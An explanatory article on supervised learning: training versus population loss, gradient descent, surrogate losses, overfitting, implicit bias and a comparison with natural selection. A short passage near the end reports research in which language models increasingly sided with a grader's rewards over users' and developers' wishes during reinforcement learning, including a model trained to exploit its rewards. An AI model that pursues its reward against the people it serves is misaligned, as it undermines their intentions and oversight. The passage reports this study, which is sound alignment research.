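# Training loss as the selection signal, and the trade-off between fitting and generalising

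## The quantities involved in training and testing a model

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a computer fits a function to examples with known answers and then applies it to new cases. The computer fits the function by lowering the training loss, a number that measures how badly the function does on the known examples. The goal, however, is to make good predictions on examples outside that set. Early in training, the training loss and the predictions on new examples usually improve together. Later, the model may keep fitting its training examples more closely while its predictions on new ones get worse. This raises the question of how far the fitting should go, which requires a few definitions to state exactly.

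### Models and loss functions

A model is a function f(x; θ) that takes an input x, such as the pixels of a photograph, and outputs a prediction. The parameters θ are a list of adjustable numbers. The simplest case is a straight line, f(x; θ) = wx + b, with two parameters, w and b. A neural network applies many such linear maps in layers, with a simple nonlinear function between layers, and a large one has billions of parameters.

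*Machine Learning* (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), a review chapter for particle physicists, uses the example of a detector with d sensors. Each input lists d energy readings, and the label y is 0 if an electron caused them and 1 if a proton did. No one can write down the rule that connects readings to particles, but a simulator can produce labelled pairs, and training is the search for values of the model's parameters θ that predict the labels well. A loss function takes a prediction and the true label and returns a number that measures how bad the prediction is.

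The usual choice for numerical labels is squared loss, (y − ŷ)², where y is the label and ŷ is the prediction. If the temperature reaches 20 degrees, a forecast of 17 has a loss of 9 and a forecast of 14 has a loss of 36. One large miss can outweigh several small ones, which makes squared loss sensitive to outliers. The function with the lowest expected squared loss returns the mean label for each input.

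For categories the model gives each possible answer a probability, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability on the right one:

ℓ = −ln p(y | x; θ)

A prediction that gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.105. At 0.5 the loss is 0.693, and at 0.01 it is 4.605. The loss has no upper limit, and one confident mistake that gives the right answer a probability of 0.01 adds as much loss as about 44 predictions at 0.9. Language models train on the same loss, with the text so far as the input and the next word or word fragment as the label.

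### Training loss and population loss

Given n labelled examples, the training loss is the average cost over them:

L_train(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

A model that assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01 to the right answers to three examples has a training loss of 1.801. Statisticians call training loss the empirical risk, and *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes supervised deep learning as empirical risk minimisation over sets of neural networks.

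The population loss, or risk, is the expected cost on a fresh example from the same source. If P is the probability distribution from which examples come, then

L_pop(θ) = E[ℓ(f(x; θ), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P

The generalisation gap is L_pop minus L_train. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, describes the population loss as the ideal quantity and the empirical loss as the computable one. L_train can be computed from the data at hand, but L_pop depends on P, that is, on how often every possible input occurs and with which labels. The chapter *Generalization* in Dive into Deep Learning, an online textbook, notes that computing L_pop exactly would take either the precise form of that distribution or an infinite stream of examples. Even the best possible model can have a population loss above zero. If inputs of some kind have the label 1 in 80%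 of cases and 0 in the rest, the best prediction for them is a probability of 0.8 for label 1, and its expected cross-entropy is 0.500.

How good a substitute is the training loss? That depends on when the model was chosen. Suppose someone fixes θ before looking at the sample. Each of the n costs is then a random draw whose mean is L_pop(θ), and an average of such draws has the same mean, so the training loss is an unbiased estimate of the population loss. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) states this for every fixed hypothesis, and everything hangs on the word "fixed". The size of the likely error is also known. For losses between 0 and 1, Cho (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a set of lecture notes from New York University, applies Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its mean. With probability at least 1 − δ,

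L_pop(θ) < L_train(θ) + √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05 the margin is 0.043.

Training breaks the condition because it tries many values of θ and keeps one whose loss on this very sample is low. A low loss may reflect a good rule or a lucky fit to these particular examples, and selecting on loss favours both. As an extreme case, suppose there are eight examples with yes-or-no labels and 500 rules that each guess at random. The chance that at least one rule gets all eight right is about 86%. That rule would have a training error of zero and a population error of one half. The average error on the sample is an unbiased estimate for any rule fixed in advance, but it becomes biased when the rule is chosen because that error is low.

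Cho calls this the catch in the bound and corrects for it when there is a finite list of K candidates. The probability that at least one of the K estimates is badly off is at most the sum of the K separate probabilities, so ln(2/δ) in the bound becomes ln(2K/δ). For a million candidates the margin grows from 0.043 to 0.094, and it holds for whichever candidate the procedure picks. A long list therefore widens the margin only moderately, provided the candidates can be counted. The parameters of a neural network vary continuously, so its candidates cannot be counted this way.

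### Gradient descent

The standard way to lower the training loss is gradient descent. The gradient, written ∇L_train(θ), is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased. *Learning Without Training* (2026) describes the method in two steps: begin with an initial guess of the parameters, then move them by some step in the direction opposite to the gradient. Repeating the second step gives

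θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L_train(θₜ)

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

A model with one parameter shows the effect of the learning rate, η. Let f(x; w) = wx, with squared loss and a single example, x = 2 and y = 6, so that the loss is zero at w = 3. At w = 1 the prediction is 2, the loss is 16 and the slope is −16. A learning rate of 0.05 moves w to 1.8 and reduces the loss to 5.76; a second step moves w to 2.28 and reduces the loss to 2.07. A learning rate of 0.3 moves w from 1 to 5.8, well past the target, and the loss rises to 31.4. Cho shows that the learning rate with the largest guaranteed progress is 1 divided by the fastest rate at which the slope can change. Here that rate is 8, and a learning rate of 0.125 moves w from 1 to 3 in one step. Nobody has such an exact figure for a large network, and practitioners usually find the learning rate by trial and error.

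Computing the exact gradient requires a pass over all n examples at every step. This is too slow with millions of examples, so in practice each step uses the average gradient over a small random subset, called a mini-batch. This method is called stochastic gradient descent. The mini-batch gradient equals the exact gradient on average, but it is noisy. Near a minimum, the exact gradient approaches zero while the noise remains, so a step can raise the training loss. This is one reason to reduce the learning rate as training goes on.

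An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. With 50,000 examples and mini-batches of 100, an epoch takes 500 updates. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters at one moment in training. A training run therefore yields a series of models, one for each checkpoint, and someone must choose among them. Cho describes the usual practice as keeping a set of checkpoints and picking the best by a criterion other than the training loss, and he identifies this as the point where optimisation and learning diverge.

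### Why a substitute for accuracy is necessary

People who use a classifier mostly care about accuracy, the share of cases it gets right. The corresponding loss is the zero-one loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so its average is the error rate. Gradient descent cannot use this loss because, as Cho explains, it is piecewise constant in the parameters. A very small change to θ almost never flips a prediction, so the slope is zero nearly everywhere and gives no direction in which to move. For example, an update might raise the probability on the right one of two answers from 0.40 to 0.45. The model still picks the wrong answer, so the zero-one loss stays at 1, but the improvement lowers the cross-entropy from 0.916 to 0.799.

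The number of errors can be minimised directly in small cases, but the obstacle in larger ones is finding a method that needs little enough computation. *Deep-ICE* (2025) presents an algorithm for two-layer networks that finds the lowest possible number of training errors by enumeration. There are infinitely many ways to cut a D-dimensional space with a hyperplane, but the algorithm needs to check only the hyperplanes that pass through D of the data points. Their number grows roughly as the D-th power of the number of examples. With 1,000 examples and ten input features, there are already about 2.6 × 10²³ hyperplanes to check for one hidden unit, and a network with K units requires a search through combinations of K hyperplanes.

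Training therefore uses a surrogate loss, a differentiable function that stands in for the error rate. The usual requirement for a surrogate is consistency, which *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022) defines to mean that any sequence of classifiers that drives the expected surrogate loss to its minimum also drives the expected zero-one loss to its minimum. Cross-entropy meets this requirement. Duarte and colleagues show that its expected value is lowest when the model outputs the true probability of each category given the input. Choosing the most probable category then produces as few errors as the data allow. Consistency can be laborious to check for other losses, so Khurana, Kimpara and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Conditions for Differentiable Surrogate Losses*, look for an easier check for convex differentiable losses. They prove that a simpler condition suffices,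 under mild assumptions, when the model's output is a single number. They also construct a counterexample showing that this condition fails in higher dimensions, where a stronger one is needed.

Consistency describes the limit in which the population loss reaches its minimum. Short of that limit, the surrogate loss and the error rate can rank two models differently. Suppose model A assigns a probability of 0.6 to the right answer in each of three two-way choices, while model B assigns 0.99, 0.99 and 0.45. Model A gets all three right, with an average cross-entropy of 0.511. Model B gets one wrong, but its average cross-entropy is only 0.273, so it ranks above A by loss and below A by error rate.

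### Training, validation and test data

The training loss of a trained model is a biased estimate, so an unbiased one requires examples that had no influence on the parameters. Researchers usually divide the available data into three parts. The training set is used to compute the gradients. The validation set is used to choose between models, such as which checkpoint to keep or which learning rate to use, and the average loss on it is the validation loss. The test set is used only after those choices have been made, and the error on it is the figure to report.

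A test set separate from the validation set is necessary because choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss biases that loss, just as training biases the training loss, though the choice is among far fewer candidates. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), if k models are fixed independently of n held-out examples, the estimates for all of them are accurate to about √(log k / n). If each new model may depend on the scores of earlier ones, the bias can reach √(k/n). For 100 models and 10,000 examples, these values are about 0.02 and 0.10, ignoring constants. Despite this worst case, replication studies suggest that popular benchmarks remained informative after years of reuse. The paper attributes this to similarity between competing models, which means that a hundred of them have fewer than a hundred independent chances of a lucky score. The boundary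 between validation and test data is often blurred in practice. *Dive into Deep Learning*, for example, notes that the accuracies in its own experiments are really validation accuracies, because it uses no true test set.

All of this assumes that the examples in the three sets, and future cases, are drawn independently from one distribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls this a mathematical idealisation, and Cho says that it does not hold in reality but is a reasonable starting point. Large errors can result when it fails. For example, physicists often train a classifier on equal numbers of signal and background events, although signal may be very rare in the experiment. An output of 0.9 from such a classifier means a 90% chance of signal only if the two are equally common. If one event in a thousand is signal, and the events otherwise look as they did in training, the same output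 means a chance of about 0.9%, by Bayes' theorem. A validation set with the same artificial balance would not reveal this error.

Where the assumption holds, the validation loss follows the population loss up to sampling error, and plotting it beside the training loss shows how a run is going. Duarte and colleagues give an example where the training loss keeps falling while the held-out loss begins to rise at around 26,000 updates. The figures below are invented but follow the same pattern.

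| After epoch | Training loss | Validation loss | Difference | State of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.02 | underfitting |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.04 | underfitting |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.08 | underfitting, close to the best point |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.14 | best point |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.26 | overfitting |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.41 | overfitting |

Up to epoch 3, what the model learns from its training examples also helps on new ones. From epoch 5 on, fitting the training examples more closely makes predictions on new examples worse, which is overfitting. By epoch 6 the model has its lowest training loss, but its validation loss is higher than at epoch 2. The difference between the columns, which estimates the generalisation gap, widens from the start, even while the model is improving. The checkpoint after epoch 1 has the smallest gap but is the worst of the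 six.

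## How the loss selects a model during training

"Selection" commonly describes two processes that use the loss differently. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss from a set of six is selection in the everyday sense, since it compares models that already exist. Gradient descent, which produced those checkpoints, works with only one model at a time and uses the loss to change it a little at every step.

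### Comparing finished models and adjusting a single one

Empirical risk minimisation, taken literally, is a comparison. It returns the parameter values with the lowest training loss in some set Θ:

θ̂ = argmin L_train(θ), over all θ in Θ

The definition does not specify how to find θ̂. When Θ is a short list, a computer can score every entry and keep the best. For sets too large to list, evolutionary search makes altered copies of a model, scores them, keeps the better ones and repeats. Researchers also train one network from several random starting points, compare the finished models and keep the best.

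Comparing candidates requires only one number for each, so it works even with the zero-one loss, which has no useful slope. But finding the lowest-scoring of 1,000 candidates takes 1,000 evaluations of the loss and yields at most about ten bits of information. Gradient descent gets much more information from each evaluation. It uses backpropagation, an algorithm that applies the chain rule of calculus backwards through the layers of a network, to compute the slope for every parameter with only as much computation as a few evaluations. It then adjusts all the parameters at once, each in proportion to its slope.

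A gradient descent step is selective only in the sense that, among all very small steps of a given length, the one opposite to the gradient lowers the loss most. There are no rival models to reject during the step.

The difference also affects the guarantees. Cho's correction for choosing among K candidates assumes a list fixed before looking at the sample. A run of 1,000 steps passes through 1,000 parameter settings, but each depends on the labels through the earlier gradients, so it would be wrong to use K = 1,000 in the bound. Gradient descent also does not always approach a best setting θ̂, because one may not exist. In the example below, the loss can get arbitrarily close to zero, but no finite weights bring it to zero.

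### A classifier with ten examples

A very small classifier shows what gradient descent favours. It has ten training examples, each with a true class of +1 or −1. Every input has one shared feature, s, which equals the true class. Each input also has ten private features, one for each example. The third private feature, for instance, is 1 for example 3 and 0 for the others. Nine examples have the correct label, but the tenth has true class +1 and label −1.

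The model gives the shared feature a weight a and the private feature of example i a weight bᵢ. Its score for example i is

zᵢ = a·sᵢ + bᵢ

and it predicts +1 when the score is positive. The loss is the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−yz)), where y is the recorded label. This is the cross-entropy of the previous section, with 1/(1 + e^(−z)) as the probability of class +1. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label of example i, the slopes of the training loss are

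∂L/∂a = −(1/10) Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ) yᵢ sᵢ

∂L/∂bᵢ = −(1/10) (1 − pᵢ) yᵢ

With all weights at zero, every pᵢ is 0.5. In the sum for the shared weight, the nine correct examples contribute +0.5 each and the tenth contributes −0.5. The total is 4, which is divided by the ten examples to give a slope of size 0.4. Each private weight gets a contribution from only one example, so its slope has size 0.05. The shared weight therefore grows eight times as fast at first.

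With a learning rate of 1, the first step moves the shared weight to 0.4 and each private weight by 0.05 towards its recorded label. The average training loss falls from 0.693 to 0.532. The loss on each correctly labelled example drops to 0.493, while the loss on the mislabelled tenth example rises to 0.883. The model now gives the tenth example a score of 0.35, so it predicts the true class, +1, instead of the recorded label, and someone who knew the true class might want to stop training here.

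Further steps change the balance. The table gives the size of the slope on each kind of weight as training goes on.

| Steps taken | Shared weight | Private weight, correct label | Private weight, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.292 | 0.039 | 0.059 |
| 4 | 0.134 | 0.023 | 0.070 |
| 8 | 0.065 | 0.015 | 0.072 |

The slope on the shared weight shrinks because the model already predicts the nine correctly labelled examples well. Meanwhile, the slope on the tenth private weight grows because the shared weight makes the model increasingly confident in an answer that contradicts the recorded label. After eight steps, this slope is the steepest of the eleven. After 34 steps, the private weight outweighs the shared one on the tenth example, and the model reproduces all ten recorded labels, including the wrong one.

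The model learns the shared pattern first here because nine examples push the same weight in the same direction, but this doesn't stop it from also fitting the wrong label. The slope on the tenth private weight is (1 − p₁₀)/10, which is positive for all finite weights, so every step moves that weight further towards the wrong label.

### What the gradient contains

The same structure holds for a two-class neural network of any size. By the chain rule, example i contributes

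−(1 − pᵢ) yᵢ ∇zᵢ

to the gradient, where ∇zᵢ lists how the score of that example would respond to each parameter. The label enters only through the factor in front. An example whose recorded label already has a probability of 0.99 enters with a factor of 0.01, and one at 0.01 enters with 0.99. Training therefore concentrates on the examples that the model predicts worst. This is efficient when those are the hard cases, but mislabelled examples are also among the worst predicted. After eight steps in the small classifier, the factor is 0.72 for the tenth example and 0.15 for each of the others.

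This factor does not distinguish a labelling error from an exception to the pattern. If the tenth label were correct and the example were a real exception, such as a penguin among flying birds, the features and label would be the same numbers, so every update would also be the same. Treating the two cases differently requires information from outside the training loss, such as a second opinion on the label or results on held-out examples.

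The gradient also carries no information about why a prediction is right. Suppose the classifier has a second shared feature that takes the same value as the first on all ten examples, as might happen if every photograph of a boat also showed water. Both weights start with a slope of 0.4 and stay equal throughout training, so the prediction depends equally on the two features. If the features disagree on a new input, their contributions cancel, even though only one of them may be relevant to the class.

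*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes a similar case from reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward instead of a correct label. In this case, a program learns to find its way through mazes and receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door. All the doors in training are red, so a program that goes to doors and a program that goes to red things earn the same rewards, and further training on those mazes cannot distinguish them. The two programs behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

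When the criterion has several parts, the gradient follows whichever part a small change to the current parameters can improve. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, gives the example of a reward with one part for a correct answer and another for putting the answer in a box. If the problems are too hard for the model, the format reward climbs to its maximum and the output looks more and more like a solution, but accuracy stays near zero. Similarly, in supervised training, a model can lower its loss by learning how common each label is before it has learned anything about the inputs.

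The training loss does not measure behaviour on inputs that the training data do not cover. If the small classifier had an eleventh private feature that was 0 in every training example, the slope on its weight would be exactly zero at every step, so the weight would keep its starting value. If that value were −3, the model would misclassify a new input of class +1 that has this feature, because the shared weight is only 1.49 after eight steps. The training loss would be the same with a starting value of 0 or +3. In a large network, the examples share most of their parameters, so training does change behaviour on such inputs, but only as a by-product of changes that lowered the loss on the training examples. This by-product is sometimes what people want, and generalisation depends on it.

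### The comparison with natural selection

People often liken gradient descent to natural selection, although natural selection acts on many competing individuals and uses no gradient. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, make the comparison precise for a procedure that mutates a single neural network. The procedure adds a small random number to every parameter, each drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and computes the loss again. It keeps the change if the loss has not risen and otherwise restores the old parameters. The researchers prove that for very small σ the parameters follow gradient descent plus random noise, and that averaging over many repetitions removes the noise. This happens because every mutation that lowers the loss has an equally likely opposite mutation that raises it, and the procedure keeps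 only the one that lowers it.

The acceptance rule determines which form of gradient descent results. If the procedure accepts only mutations that lower the loss, the average move per mutation has the same length, σ/√(2π), however steep the loss is. If it also accepts some increases in the loss, with a probability that falls exponentially with their size, the average move is proportional to the gradient, as in ordinary gradient descent.

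Whitelam and colleagues also tested the result with mutations of finite size. They trained a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters to reproduce a sine curve, and the average of 100 mutated networks was nearly identical to the network trained by gradient descent. Individual runs can differ greatly from gradient descent even when their average follows it, as happened with 1,000 runs of a shallower network under the looser acceptance rule. With larger mutations, the average no longer matches gradient descent, though the network may still learn.

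The result describes the direction of change but doesn't address efficiency. A mutation of 7,489 parameters has a length of about 87σ, but under the strict rule it moves the network only 0.4σ along the gradient on average, about half a percent of its length. For a billion parameters, the proportion is about one part in 80,000.

Natural selection moves organisms up the gradient of fitness on average, just as training moves a model down the gradient of the loss. Suppose a parent leaves one exact copy and one mutant, and one of the two becomes the next parent, with the fitter one more likely to be chosen. A mutation changes a trait by +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, and fitness rises by 2 for each unit of the trait. If the probability of being chosen is a logistic function of the difference in fitness, the mutant replaces the copy in 55% of cases when the change is helpful and in 45% when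 it is harmful. The trait then moves toward higher fitness by an average of 0.005 per generation. Doubling the slope of fitness roughly doubles this average change.

The argument requires six assumptions, and real organisms violate all of them to some degree. Fitness must be a fixed function of the genome, but in nature it also depends on the climate, other species and how common a trait already is. A closer parallel in machine learning is a program that trains against copies of itself, so that the task changes as the program improves. The genome must be a fixed-length list of continuous numbers for a gradient to exist, but DNA consists of discrete letters and varies in length. Mutations must be equally likely in every direction, or the average change will lean towards the directions in which they are more common. They must also be vanishingly small, because the effect of a larger mutation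 depends on the curvature of fitness as well as its slope.

The two remaining assumptions are that the population is a single line of descent and that its members do not mix their genes. A larger population still fits if mutations are so rare that each one spreads to everybody or dies out before the next appears. It also fits if members mix their genes, as long as the mixing eventually reaches the whole population and the mutations are too small to affect each other's chances of spreading. This version is closer to sexual reproduction, but it rules out speciation, in which one population splits into two that adapt separately. Gradient descent has no counterpart to speciation because it holds only one set of parameters at a time.

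Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, puts both processes into a single equation:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here f is the slope of performance with respect to each parameter, M is a matrix that rescales the slopes, b covers influences such as momentum carried over from earlier steps, and ξ is noise. For natural selection, M is the covariance matrix of the traits in the population, so a trait that does not vary cannot respond to selection, even if changing it would help. Plain gradient descent multiplies every slope by the same constant and needs no variation. Frank calls the equation a notational partition of change, so fitting both processes to it does not show that they would reach similar solutions.

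Sceptics of the equivalence have a good argument that the noise differs. In stochastic gradient descent, the noise comes from the choice of examples, which gives it a structure. If a mini-batch in the small classifier contains only example 3, the update changes the shared weight and the third private weight together and leaves the other nine unchanged. A random mutation changes all eleven weights independently. The two methods may have the same average step, but they take different paths, which can affect which solution training reaches. It is also not very surprising that the average step follows the gradient, because a method that makes only tiny changes and treats all directions alike has no other direction to follow. Many quite different algorithms would also follow the gradient on average.

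Another objection concerns what the two processes act on. CuriousApe11 (2023), in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, a question on the forum LessWrong, points out that natural selection shapes the brain's architecture, initial wiring and learning rules, whereas gradient descent is itself a learning rule, which engineers choose along with the architecture. On this view, a genome corresponds to the design of a network and its training procedure, and the trained parameters correspond to what an animal learns in its lifetime. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, broadly agrees in his reply, but adds that a school of thought associated with Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby gives learning within a lifetime a smaller role. Another reply suggests comparing gradient descent to the bacterium *E. coli*, which swims straight for longer when food is plentiful and tumbles in random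 directions when it is not. This moves it towards food without any need for competitors. A single bacterium adjusting its course is closer to a training run than a population is, although, like a population, it has to find the slope by trial.

These objections do not affect the mathematics, but they limit how much we can infer about trained networks from what evolution has produced. Direct experiments on networks are better evidence where they exist.

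### Shaped by a criterion or aiming at it

Evolution also provides the standard example of a system that does not pursue the criterion that shaped it. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the criterion behind a system's design from any goal that the system itself searches for ways to reach. A bottle cap holds water in because a designer looked for a shape that would, but the cap does no searching. Evolution favoured genetic fitness and produced humans, who do search and plan, and some of whom plan to have no children. The ten-example classifier is like the cap, because none of its eleven weights represents the loss, and in use it has no label from which to compute one. In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner made a related argument that reward in reinforcement learning strengthens the computations that led to it and need not become the trained program's goal. An essay in reply, *two notions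 of a goal*, accepts that such programs typically do not learn to pursue reward as such, but argues that a program which keeps learning while it acts needs some measure of success to decide when to explore and when to use what it knows, and that reward is that measure. Language models complicate the matter because they learn about rewards and graders from text before their reinforcement learning begins. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues trained models on synthetic documents that changed their beliefs about what a grader rewards, so that the grader's preferences conflicted with the wishes of users or developers. The models' tendency to side with the grader trended upwards during reinforcement learning. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33% in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and 86% in a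 version that the researchers had deliberately trained to exploit its rewards. Some trained models therefore do come to follow the criterion that selected them to a measurable degree, but it takes an experiment to establish this, because selection alone does not imply it.

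## What a low training loss leaves undecided

A large network usually has many parameter settings that bring the training loss close to zero, and these settings can give very different predictions on new inputs. The loss is about equally low at all of them, so a low loss does not determine which one training reaches, and researchers still disagree about what does.

### Networks that fit random labels

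Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one, which left no relationship between images and labels to learn. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. They then trained several standard networks to classify the images, using the same settings as for the real labels. The runs below used no explicit regularisation, meaning no penalty or other device added to improve predictions on new examples.

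| Network | Real labels: training accuracy | Real labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

All three networks fit the random labels almost perfectly, and on new photographs they did no better than guessing, which gets 10% right. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network reproduced 95.2% of the random labels. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels on n examples of d numbers each. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs, each cropped to 2,352 numbers, so 102,352 weights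 are enough for such a network, fewer than the 1.6 million in the Inception network.

The same architecture and training procedure can therefore reach the same training accuracy with a test accuracy of either 86% or 10%, so a low training loss can't by itself explain why a network generalises. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the experiment also counts against a classical explanation, that the network can in practice reach only a small set of simple functions despite its millions of parameters. If the set were small, the training error would stay close to the population error, so the unavoidable errors on random labels would also show up in training, and they do not.

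A network trained on real labels does more than memorise them. It gets 86% of new photographs right, which a lookup table of the training photographs would not do. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the test error rose gradually with the proportion randomised, so the networks still learned from the remaining real labels while fitting the random ones. Regularisation also helped. Random cropping and a penalty on large weights raised the Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, but the network had most of its ability to generalise without them.

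The good and the bad network had different labels to fit, so the comparison leaves open whether a bad solution also exists for the real labels. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) trained networks on 11 examples with a "poisoned" loss that also rewarded wrong answers on five test examples. The networks fit the training examples but failed on the test examples, so bad solutions do exist, but ordinary training did not normally find them.

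### Two exact fits of the same ten labels

The ten-example classifier from the previous section is small enough that we can write down both kinds of solution. Nine of its labels agree with the shared feature and the tenth contradicts it. One way to fit all ten is to set the shared weight to 0 and each private weight to +1 or −1, matching the sign of that example's recorded label. A new input has the shared feature but none of the ten private ones, so its score is 0 and the prediction is no better than chance.

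Another solution uses the shared feature. To compare the two fairly, let the margin be the smallest value of yᵢzᵢ over the training examples, that is, the score in favour of the recorded label where it is weakest. Doubling all the weights doubles the margin without changing any prediction, so the useful comparison is how long the list of weights must be to reach a margin of 1. If the shared weight is a, between 0 and 1, the nine private weights with correct labels need size 1 − a and the tenth needs 1 + a. The squared length is

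a² + 9(1 − a)² + (1 + a)²

and it is smallest at a = 8/11. The nine private weights then have size 3/11 and the tenth has size 19/11. The squared length is 4.18, against 10 for the solution that ignores the shared feature. A new input gets a score of 8/11 in favour of its true class, so this classifier is right on every new input, although it also reproduces the wrong label. (Fitting a wrong label is not always so harmless.)

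Gradient descent favours the shorter solution, and the reason is easiest to see with squared loss. Each update adds a combination of the training inputs to the weights, so weights that start at zero always remain such a combination. In this classifier, that means the shared weight must equal the total size of the nine private weights minus the size of the tenth. The solution with private weights of size 1 has a shared weight of 0, but it would need a shared weight of 8 to meet this condition, so gradient descent can't reach it. Only one combination of the training inputs fits all the labels exactly, and Zhang and colleagues show that it is also the shortest exact fit. Here it is the solution with a weight of 8/11 on the shared feature.

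Cross-entropy is less simple because no finite weights bring it to zero. The weights keep growing, and only their direction can settle. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove where it settles for linear classifiers. If some weights classify every training example correctly and the learning rate is small enough, then after t steps

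w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest list of weights with a margin of 1 and ρ(t) grows much more slowly than ln t. The direction of the weights therefore tends to that of ŵ, known as the maximum-margin solution, from any starting point. This happens because the slope of the logistic loss falls exponentially as an example's margin grows. Late in training, only the examples with the smallest margins still contribute noticeably to the gradient, and the weights grow in the directions that raise those margins. Nothing in the loss asks for a large margin relative to the length of the weights, so researchers call the preference an implicit bias of gradient descent.

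The weights approach the direction of ŵ very slowly. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but for almost all datasets the distance to the final direction falls only as 1/ln t. In the ten-example classifier, the ratio of the shared weight to the tenth private weight should end at 8/19, or 0.42. The ratio is 0.99 after 34 steps, when the model first fits every label. It falls to about 0.53 after 1,000 steps and 0.46 after a million. Between step 1,000 and step one million, the training loss falls by a factor of about a thousand. Soudry and colleagues offer this slow convergence as a reason training can keep improving a model long after its training error has reached zero.

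Even with the same loss, data and model, the bias depends on the method. According to Soudry and colleagues, Adam, a popular optimiser that adapts the learning rate for each parameter, has a different bias. Coordinate descent changes one weight at a time and, with small steps, tends towards the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights. In the ten-example classifier, that solution has a weight of 1 on the shared feature, 0 on nine private features and a weight of size 2 on the tenth, so it treats the mislabelled example as a lone exception.

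For linear classifiers, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains generalisation with standard bounds, which imply that predictors with a large margin generalise well. But the length of the weights is a poor guide to generalisation when comparing different representations of the data. Zhang and colleagues classified MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using the shortest weights that fit the training data exactly, and got a test error of 1.2%. After they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the length rose from about 220 to 390 while the error fell to 0.6%. They call the minimum-norm idea "only a very small piece of the generalization story". Soudry and colleagues' theorem covers neural networks only in a restricted case where a single layer is trained.

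### The optimiser or the volume of parameter space

Another explanation, which Chiang and colleagues call the volume hypothesis, doesn't depend on gradient descent. Most of the parameter settings that fit the data might generalise well, in which case almost any method of finding one would work.

It holds in the ten-example classifier. Suppose someone uses no optimiser, but draws all eleven weights independently from one distribution that is symmetric around zero, such as a bell curve, and keeps the result only if it fits all ten recorded labels. To fit them, the shared weight must be larger than nine of the other weights and smaller than the tenth, after some of their signs are flipped. This happens with probability 1/110. The shared weight is then the second-largest of eleven random numbers, so it is negative only if at least ten of them are. As a result, 99.4% of the random classifiers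 that fit the ten labels are right on new inputs.

In this calculation, a "simpler" rule is one that random weights are more likely to produce. The probability that all ten labels follow the shared feature is 1/11. With one specified exception it is 1/110, and with five specified exceptions it is 1/2,772. If all 1,024 possible labellings were equally likely, each would have a probability of 1/1,024. Rules that use the shared feature occupy more of the parameter space because they let the private weights vary more.

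Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues looked for the same effect in neural networks. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), they estimated how likely stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is to end at a particular function after fitting the training set, and compared this with how likely random parameters that fit the training set are to give the same function. The two probabilities correlated well, and in both cases a tiny fraction of functions accounted for most of the probability. They conclude that SGD "is not itself the primary source of inductive bias", meaning the tendency to prefer some functions over others that fit equally well. A later paper from the group, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023; published in Nature Communications in 2025), found that the probability of a function under random parameters can fall roughly exponentially with its complexity, according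 to the summary in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026). Changing the networks to weaken this preference for simple functions also makes them generalise worse.

Even if the two sets of probabilities are correlated, SGD could still do better than random sampling, so a direct comparison is more informative. Chiang and colleagues drew random parameters until the network classified every training example correctly, a procedure known as guess and check. With small training sets, the resulting networks had test accuracies comparable to those of networks trained with SGD. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* had earlier reported training one network with 13 methods, two of which used no gradients. All 13 versions generalised far better than a linear model.

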